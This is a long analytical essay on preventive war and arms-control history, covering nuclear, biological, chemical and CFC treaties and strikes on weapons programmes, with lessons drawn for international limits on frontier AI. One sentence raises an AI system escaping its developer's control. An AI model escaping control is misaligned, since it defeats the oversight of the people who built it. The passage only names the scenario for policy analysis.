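| A 30% risk that its chance falls to 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.52 | Peace |
| A 40% risk that its chance falls to 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.46 | Strike |
| Its chance falls to 0.2 for certain, and war costs 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

An inspection removes the motive for a strike if it brings q below a third, but it could create one if it finds something alarming and raises q above that level. More information therefore doesn't always bring peace, as Powell illustrates with the 1930s. At first Britain was deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims and made concessions to him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, and it went to war.

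A much higher cost of war also removes the motive. If war costs the declining state 0.6, striking is worth only 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. The state can get that much from peace in the first period alone, even if it gets nothing afterwards. At any higher cost, striking is worse than peace, however far the state's chances of winning will fall.

A war between nuclear powers would do far more damage than this, so even a small risk of one could deter a strike. If the attacker would lose 20 in a nuclear war, ten times the value of the good, then a 3% chance that the strike leads to one adds 0.6 to its expected loss. A leader who believes that a limited strike or sabotage carries almost no risk of escalation would count almost none of that loss.

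Moderate costs of war do not always prevent a strike. Raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the value of striking to 1.3. But it also lowers the value of peace to 1.0, because the rival knows that the declining state will be more reluctant to fight later, which weakens that state's bargaining position. The declining state therefore still strikes. This result depends on the rival making the offers and keeping everything saved by avoiding war. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and war destroys a fraction of the good. If both sides care enough about the future, a strike requires the declining state's chance of winning to fall by more than 11 percentage points when war destroys a tenth of the good, and by more than 50 when it destroys a third. When war destroys half, no fall is large enough to cause a strike.

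Powell also describes how the expense of deterring a rival can motivate war, even without a shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, whereas a successful war could end the expense. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war. An AI race could create similar pressure if each side had to keep spending heavily just to stay safe.

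### Hidden programmes and mistaken attacks

The declining state may not even know whether its rival is building anything. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rivals could see these investments perfectly, the threat of attack would deter the state from making them, and there would be peace. But if the state can build in secret, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before anyone can react. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building one.

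Suppose, in the example, that building the weapon lowers the rising state's payoff by 0.1 and that the declining state has an even chance of detecting the programme in time. If the declining state never struck without evidence, the rising state would gain from building in secret. Success would raise its second-period share from 0.3 to 0.9, and it would succeed half the time, for an average gain of 0.3. But if the rising state always built, the declining state should strike even when it found nothing.

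Neither state can follow a predictable policy, so both have to choose at random. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its behaviour, the rising state builds half the time. When the declining state finds no evidence of building, it strikes with probability two thirds. Two thirds of these strikes hit a state that was building nothing, because the declining state is willing to choose at random only when the risk of a hidden weapon is exactly one third. These mistaken strikes happen even though both states are rational and well informed about each other's aims.

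Better detection could prevent these wars. If the declining state caught a secret programme 90% of the time, the rising state would gain only 0.06 on average from building. That is less than the cost of building, so it would not build and its rival would have no reason to strike. In the appendix to their article, Debs and Monteiro prove that better information lowers both the probability of preventive war in their model and the share of these wars that are mistaken. A scholar replying on the political science blog Duck of Minerva adds that inspections raise the cost of building weapons, which makes a promise not to build them more credible. In the example, a building cost above 0.3 would deter the rising state even if detection stayed at 50%.

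Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, are less optimistic about monitoring. In their model, a nuclear programme makes progress by chance over many periods while a rival watches it imperfectly. If there is no deal, the rival waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. It may wait too long and face a surprise weapon, or misread the signs and attack by mistake. Once the weapon exists, war does not happen in the model, but the rival has to accept worse terms, so it is tempted to attack beforehand.

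One study concludes that better monitoring may encourage states to start programmes, possibly because a rival with a clear view can safely wait, which gives the builder more time before it faces an attack. This can be consistent with Debs and Monteiro's result, which applies to a single decision to build. Inspections that come with a firm limit should be safer than surveillance that only helps a rival time an attack.

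In later work on deals to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach one when a programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. An early deal depends on the threat of sanctions, while a late one depends on the threat of immediate conflict but has to offer more to the state running the programme. If that state expects a generous late offer, it will refuse an early one. If AI follows the same pattern, governments that wait for clear proof of danger before they negotiate may have to offer more, and they give developers a reason to continue in the meantime.

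### How well does the model fit AI?

The model predicts a strike only if the declining state expects a large, rapid shift in power. It is unclear how large any shift from AI would be or when it would happen. Rapid progress on software tasks doesn't show how likely a country is to win a war, especially as the same AI models also help defenders. Nuclear weapons make a sudden collapse in power less likely, unless AI could stop a rival from using them.

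A state that plans to wait until the last moment to strike has to recognise that moment. This is harder with AI than with a nuclear programme because AI development has no agreed endpoint comparable to building a bomb. Models have surprised even Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenAI, which could test them directly, and a foreign intelligence service would probably know less. The state could attack years too early or find that the shift in power had already happened.

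This uncertainty can make war less likely. Bas and Schub (2017) argue in *Peaceful Uncertainty* that standard models predict too many wars because they assume states know about power shifts in advance. When states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, commitment problems still cause war, but less often. In the example, a leader who thinks a collapse is possible but unlikely has no reason to strike.

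Leaders may be confident but wrong. Friedman notes in *War and Chance* that experts underestimated the risk of terrorism before 2001 and overestimated the chance that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction in 2003. In the example, a leader keeps the peace if they put the risk of collapse at 30% but goes to war if they put it at 40%. No existing test of an AI model would let a government determine which figure is right.

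A strike may also achieve less than it does in the model. Striking is worth 1.5 only because the winner keeps the good for both periods. If a strike secured the good for the first period but the rival rebuilt its programme in time for the second, striking would be worth at most 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. Peace is worth 1.1, so striking would be a mistake even if the declining state were certain that its power would collapse. This is a serious problem for any plan to bomb a data centre, because the developer may have copies of its AI model elsewhere and its researchers would still know how to build another.

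The theory also leaves out some ways that wars start. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in the models of Fearon and Powell a rising state should avoid war and wait until it is stronger, yet Germany and Japan were rising when they went to war in the Second World War. So a country whose AI programme is advancing quickly will not necessarily wait. Powell also shows that a leader may choose war even when both countries as a whole would prefer peace, if winning would help the leader stay in power.

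Finally, these models describe a rival that grows stronger and uses its strength to demand more. They don't cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control, which would also threaten the country that built it. That country would have its own reasons to stop, and its rival might need only to convince it that the danger is real.

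## What did earlier negotiations over dangerous technologies achieve?

A state that is growing stronger can reassure a rival by accepting limits that would take a long time to undo. Governments have tried to agree on such limits since 1946, first for nuclear weapons and later for biological weapons, chemical weapons and the industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One attempt failed completely, and another produced a treaty that every country has joined. Each time, negotiators had to begin while something important about the danger was uncertain.

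### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American negotiator Bernard Baruch offered to give them up if the world accepted international control of atomic energy. His speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium supplies to the plants that made bomb material, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities.

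International ownership was meant to make cheating easier to recognise. Only the Authority would be allowed to run dangerous plants, so inspectors could treat any dangerous plant run by someone else as a violation without having to work out what its owner intended. The Authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives so that it knew enough to spot misuse.

Baruch also gave an early estimate of breakout time, which is how long a state would need to gain a forbidden capability after it starts to break an agreement. A country starting from nothing might take several years to build a bomb. The plan depended on this warning time, but would have shortened it by having the Authority build peaceful plants in several countries. A government that seized one of these plants might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

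For this reason, Baruch wanted punishment to be swift and exempt from the Security Council veto, which was his main addition to the plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the officials and scientists who drafted the earlier version left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Removing the veto would have removed the legal obstacle to punishing a great power, but other states would still have had to be willing to fight it.

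The two sides also disagreed about what should come first. Baruch wanted a working system of control before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had, so the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and then negotiating how to enforce the ban. That would have required the United States to disarm with no means of checking whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. This was a commitment problem, because neither side trusted the other to carry out the later stages.

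At the end of December, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

A better offer might not have changed this. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables showing that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, so the Soviet position was less rigid than it looked. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the cables do not show that he wanted a deal. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would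 not have given up his own bomb. The American side did not consider concessions on the main points either.

The failure is therefore weak evidence against international ownership itself, but stronger evidence about what a rival will reject. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could raise the same objection to a freeze on frontier models while American models are ahead.

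International control still has supporters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would move nearly all advanced AI chips into monitored facilities. A large cluster of chips anywhere else would be a warning sign, as a nuclear plant outside international control would have been under Baruch's plan. But in 1946 only the United States had atomic weapons, so it could offer to give them up on its own. An agreement on AI would now require two rival countries and several private companies to act together.

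### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the 1960s the question was how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that there would be 15 to 20 nuclear powers by 1975, according to the Department of Energy (2021).

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two groups. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The full text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, sets out what each group gives and gets:

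- The other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and accept inspections of their civil nuclear activities (Article III).
- They keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can help them with it undertake to do so (Article IV).
- The nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else get the bomb (Article I).
- All members undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament (Article VI).

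Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors checked only the promise not to build weapons. The promise to disarm had no deadline and no means of enforcement. According to Hatz's summary of Boudreaux and colleagues, the superpowers could agree on the treaty because each was by then vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. They gave up little, because they could keep their own weapons.

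The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency checks them against what its inspectors find. It aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" in time for others to respond. For plutonium, the IAEA sets this quantity at 8 kilograms, roughly what a state might need for a first bomb.

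Accounts are of little use if a state leaves a whole programme out of them. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while under safeguards, and the IAEA uncovered it only in 1991. Until then, routine inspections had mostly covered selected points in declared facilities. In 1997 the agency's board approved the model Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state declares more of its nuclear work and inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site and to other relevant places. According to an IAEA brochure, the protocol is meant to provide assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

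States decide whether to accept the Additional Protocol, and progress has been slow. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 137 of which had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. By June 2026 the agency could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, and it was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted both agreements, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). For 2025, it could not reach any conclusion about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities.

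Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the NPT. The early treaty did not include France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina or Brazil, and Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares it to a white picket fence. Many countries also had less need for a bomb because allies had promised to defend them. South Africa gave up its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991, and the IAEA verified that it had dismantled its programme. Article X lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

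The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, but have since found it increasingly hard to agree. The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and complained that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to submit the text for adoption.

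Another problem was that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, as Flatoff and Kimball describe. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to reach consensus to both their resistance and the Iran war. The delegates also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). All the treaty's legal duties remain in force, and the next review is due in 2031.

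Trading restraint for civil technology could appeal to the many governments that asked for AI skills and computing power at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and some researchers have proposed AI versions of this exchange. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, would combine regulation at home and shared benefits with limits on chip exports to countries that stay out. However, the NPT mainly restrains countries that don't have nuclear weapons, while the most urgent danger from AI comes from the countries that already lead. An AI treaty on the same pattern would stop everyone else from catching up but leave OpenAI and its Chinese competitors free to build more dangerous models.

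### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons seemed easier to give up. In the late 1960s, many military officers doubted that they could use germs reliably in battle, since the effects depended on the weather and could reach their own troops. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, required all members to give up such weapons, with no exemption for any group of states, and provided for cooperation in peaceful biology.

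Genetic engineering was only just beginning, and the negotiators could not know what biology would make possible, so they defined the ban by purpose. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A ban like this does not become outdated when someone invents a new microbe. But a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may use the same equipment and germs, so an inspector would have to judge what the scientists were planning.

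The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Negotiators later tried to add an inspection system, but their talks collapsed in 2001.

The Soviet Union was one of the three countries formally responsible for the Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not demand access, and they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted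 to the programme in 1992.

Inspections would also have helped the United States, which had stopped but could not prove it. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

AI resembles biology in that the same tools serve peaceful and hostile purposes, which would complicate the narrow ban on AI-assisted biological weapons that Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council. The analogy is weaker for the size of the facilities, because a biological weapons laboratory can fit into an ordinary building, while training a frontier model today requires a data centre with a very large supply of electricity. A trained model is easier to hide than either because it is a file.

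### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons presented a similar problem on a much larger industrial scale. Factories make pesticides and plastics from many of the same substances that are used in nerve gas. When governments negotiated a ban in the 1980s, they did not know whether inspectors could detect the diversion of chemicals to weapons without disrupting the industry or revealing its trade secrets.

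From the late 1980s, several governments and companies tested inspection methods for the Chemical Weapons Convention by holding practice inspections at chemical plants. The trials showed which records and samples inspectors needed. Companies also helped work out the rules for protecting confidential information. They cooperated partly out of self-interest, because nerve gas was a tiny part of their business and any link to it hurt their reputation. The chair of the negotiations produced a single draft to settle the remaining disputes, and the Convention opened for signature in 1993.

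Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention give up chemical weapons entirely and destroy any they have. In return, they get the same promise from every other member and keep normal trade in chemicals that the treaty restricts for non-members. Like the biological treaty, it bans any toxic chemical intended for a forbidden purpose, but it also lists specific chemicals under different levels of control. Members must declare any plant that makes more than a set amount of a listed chemical to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors can visit it.

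A member can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The host may cover sensitive equipment or log off computers, but it must then show in some other way that it is obeying the treaty.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which was also the last remaining stockpile that any member had declared. The system has been less successful against states that lie. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces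 had carried out further chemical attacks.

No member has ever used a challenge inspection, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). A government that demands one may have to reveal its intelligence sources and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. A right to inspect anywhere may still deter some cheating, but nobody has shown that it would work against a determined state.

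For AI, the trial inspections may be the most useful precedent in this history. Developers worry that inspectors could leak their models or methods, and governments could test ways to prevent this before signing an agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for AI rules with binding duties and technical inspections. However, AI developers have much more to lose from strict limits than chemical companies did, so they would have more reason to resist. A chemical company could give up nerve gas and keep nearly all its sales, but an AI developer earns its money from the same models that cause concern.

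### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, shows that governments can act on incomplete evidence. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone above Antarctica. Scientists still disagreed about its cause when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Protocol in September 1987. The measurements that tied the hole to CFCs came out after the signing.

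The first limits were modest. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and developing countries got ten extra years. Members also agreed to restrict trade in these substances with countries that stayed out. A country that refused to join would lose customers and suppliers, so it could not easily profit from staying out.

Governments report their countries' production, imports and exports of CFCs. Scientists can compare the totals with measurements of the atmosphere, because the gases mix into the air and remain there for decades. In 2018 researchers found, without inspecting any factories, that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then took action against illegal producers.

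The members can also tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. If they try to reach consensus and fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt an "adjustment" to the cuts for substances already under control. Originally, this majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of those substances. Since 1990, it has instead had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of industrial ones. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. By contrast, an amendment to the NPT needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the IAEA's board, and it applies only to countries that ratify it.

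Members of the Montreal Protocol have tightened its limits by consensus, although the possibility of a vote may have made them more willing to compromise. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs in industrial countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries switch. In 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Every UN member has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

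The cuts were affordable because companies could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed strict rules for years but came to support an international limit, which would also bind its foreign competitors and create a market for its new products. A highly capable AI model has no obvious substitute, though a safer model might be one, but only if it did the same work at a similar price.

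A limit on AI could nevertheless begin in the same way, with a high cap on the compute that a developer may use for one training run and a procedure for lowering it. The procedure would matter even more than it did under the Montreal Protocol. A tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage in any year, whereas developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute, so a fixed cap would become weaker over time. There would also be no equivalent of the atmosphere, where emissions from illicit CFC production mix and anyone can measure them.

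### How AI compares

The table sets the conditions at the time of each negotiation beside those for frontier AI in 2026.

| Technology | Who was capable | Military value | Visibility | Civilian use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | The United States, with the Soviet Union several years behind | Very high | Large plants, but secret work was possible | Mostly still a hope |
| Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Five states, with many more able to follow | Very high | Tests easy to detect, hidden programmes much harder | Electricity, medicine and research |
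| Biological weapons, 1972 | Any state with a good laboratory | Doubtful | Very low | Medicine and farming |
| CFCs, 1987 | A limited number of producing countries | Very little | High, through the atmosphere | Large, but replaceable |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Dozens of states | Limited, especially for nuclear powers | Factories visible, their purpose less so | A large industry |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Mainly the United States and China | Possibly very high | Data centres visible, their work mostly hidden | Most of the economy |

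States made the deepest cuts where they expected to lose the least military power. The nuclear powers gave up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones. Low military value was not enough to ensure compliance, however, and the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty when nobody could check. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in many other ways, but the pattern is discouraging for negotiations over AI, because governments increasingly expect AI to bring military power and it is harder to observe than a chemical plant.

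The small number of leading countries is an advantage because two governments could limit nearly all frontier development without waiting for the other 191 members of the UN. But an agreement in 1946 also depended on two governments, and they failed to reach one.

Much of the recent debate is about whether AI needs an agency like the IAEA. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy involves well-defined techniques and specific materials found unevenly around the world, and sees no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. Many of the works in Hatz's review also stress that software is harder to monitor than uranium. A common answer is to count AI chips instead, since companies need large numbers of them and few factories can make the best ones. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does nothing about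 models that have already been released. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a looser arrangement, based on the international group that fights money laundering, in which countries adopt common standards and review each other's compliance without a formal treaty.

Another objection, from Horowitz and Kahn (2025) in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has no clear line between countries that have it and those that don't. Even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, but the value of AI rises by degrees. That makes it hard to say which countries an agreement should restrain, or when a developer has broken it. The idea of breakout time is also harder to apply to AI, because a country that stopped training frontier models but kept its chips could start again at once.

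However, the line for nuclear technology was less obvious than it now seems. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that most proliferation crises were about where peaceful use ended, and that states had to negotiate the answer. Baruch warned that the line between dangerous and harmless work was not fixed, and wanted it reviewed regularly. The lack of a natural threshold for AI therefore makes an agreement harder to write but does not rule one out.

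Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where AI is very different, because it helps people avoid designs that failed and discuss bold proposals more easily. Hatz is right about bold proposals. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers the years from 1944 to 1951, when, by Hatz's summary, leaders seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. But the Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if what made it fail is present again, and historians still cannot be sure whether it failed because of its terms or because Stalin was determined to have a bomb.

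Baruch presented his plan only ten months after Hiroshima, and it still failed. The Montreal negotiators succeeded without a disaster on that scale, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole. These cases give some reason to question the view of several researchers in Hatz's review, who doubt that governments will agree on AI without a shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

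## What did attacks and sabotage against weapons programmes achieve?

Governments have also tried to stop dangerous technologies by force, and nearly all the evidence comes from nuclear programmes. The usual measure of success is delay, meaning how much later a state gets the weapon than it would have without the attack. Every estimate of delay therefore depends partly on a guess about what the state would have done if left alone.

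### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Israel feared that Iraq would build a bomb, using either plutonium made in the reactor or the highly enriched uranium in its fuel. Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought Israel had to act within months or not at all, because bombing the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

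Defenders of the raid say it ended Iraq's route to a bomb, and that Saddam Hussein might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, US defense secretary during the war that followed, later thanked the Israeli air force's former commander for making that war easier.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), by contrast, used newly available Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that Iraq had no covert nuclear weapons programme before the attack. Some Iraqi scientists were interested in gaining the ability to build a bomb, but they had no clear order and no organised plan. The Osirak reactor was also badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it.

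After the raid, Saddam ordered a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff. It enriched uranium instead of making plutonium. Enrichment was slower and technically harder, but Iraq could do it in buildings foreigners did not know about. The programme was badly run, but Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

Both sides are partly right, and Braut-Hegghammer herself calls the effects mixed. The raid closed off the plutonium route, but Iraq would probably have had the most trouble cheating on that route because the reactor was closely watched. Her account also has weaknesses. Iraqi scientists who took part have a reason to blame Israel for what they did next, and Saddam was already at war with Iran and might have ordered a bomb anyway. Still, the timing of his decision makes her reading more likely.

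The secret programme ended because Iraq lost the war over Kuwait. American planners knew of only a few of its sites when the bombing began in January 1991. Inspectors found the rest afterwards and spent years dismantling what the bombs had missed.

### Syria, 2007

The most successful attack on record took place on 6 September 2007, when Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates. Israel had obtained photographs from inside the building that showed a reactor of the type North Korea uses to make plutonium. American intelligence agencies agreed that it was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for separating the plutonium from the fuel. Israel acted alone after President George W. Bush turned down its request that the United States bomb the reactor. Bush had proposed instead to expose the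 reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it.

Syria did not retaliate. Israel said nothing in public about the raid until 2018, which allowed President Bashar al-Assad to deny that he had lost anything important. His government cleared away the ruins and put up a new building on the site. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

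No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to build another reactor, and four years after the raid it fell into civil war. The delay therefore looks permanent, although the war makes it impossible to say how much of it the raid caused. It helped Israel that the programme depended on one building above ground, that the reactor had not started, and that Syria needed North Korean help it could not easily get again. Nobody knows whether Bush's plan would have worked as well.

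### Stuxnet

Sabotage can do damage without killing anyone or making clear who did it. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) at Natanz in Iran. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges after the Stuxnet cyberattack. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. The lower estimates seem more accurate, because Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing and in February 2010 it began enriching uranium to a higher level than before. The saboteurs also lost control of Stuxnet, which spread to computers in many other countries. American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with cyberattacks on US banks that began in 2011, though no one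 has shown that these were revenge for Stuxnet.

### Iraq, 2003

The invasion of Iraq shows what can happen when intelligence is wrong. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The majority cited Iraq's aluminium tubes as part of the evidence, believing they were for centrifuges, but Department of Energy specialists thought they were for rockets.

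Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed suspected weapons sites, and Iraq did not let them back until November 2002. Without inspectors there, intelligence agencies had to rely on defectors, satellite pictures and assumptions based on Iraq's earlier lies.

The returning inspectors checked the claims in Iraq. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also reported that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later.

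After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators searched the country and concluded in 2004 that it had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, so there was no programme for the invasion to delay. The invasion and the years of violence that followed killed almost 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Supporters point out that Libya gave up its own secret programme in December 2003, but Libya had been looking for a way out of sanctions for years, so the invasion was at most part of the reason.

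The inspectors were right in this case and the intelligence agencies were wrong, which is some evidence for giving inspectors more time. But a leader who distrusted Saddam had reason to doubt the inspectors, since their agency had missed his real programme in the 1980s.

### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June and bombed three nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant built inside a mountain. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could have a bomb within a year and perhaps within months. In March, however, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

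Both could have been right, because a state can shorten its breakout time without deciding to build a bomb, and Iran had done this. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on the day of the attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If enriched further to weapons grade, about 90%, this would be enough for about ten bombs. No other non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT has made such material. The day before the attack, the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June.

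Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Israel also killed nuclear scientists. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before the fighting stopped on 24 June.

Inspectors were working in Iran until the attacks began. The table compares what they could see before then with what they can see now, using IAEA reports, including *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

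| What inspectors check | Before 13 June 2025 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fordow enrichment plant | Last visit on 10 June | No access |
| Natanz pilot enrichment plant | Last visit on 11 June | No access |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 440.9 kg, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unknown |
| Installed centrifuges | More than 20,000 in three plants | Condition unknown |
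| Workshops that make centrifuges | No access since February 2021 | No access |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it on 12 June, and the agency planned to visit the next day | Exact location unknown |
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Regular inspections | Inspections, with interruptions |

Inspectors' knowledge of Iran's programme was already incomplete before the attacks. Iran had shut them out of its centrifuge workshops in 2021, after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, and the IAEA says it cannot recover the knowledge it lost then. But inspectors still had access to the uranium, which mattered most for building a bomb quickly.

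Iran and Western governments disagree about who ended that access. At the IAEA's board meeting in November 2026, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming his country would reverse cause and effect, according to the Iranian state media report *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). At the same meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

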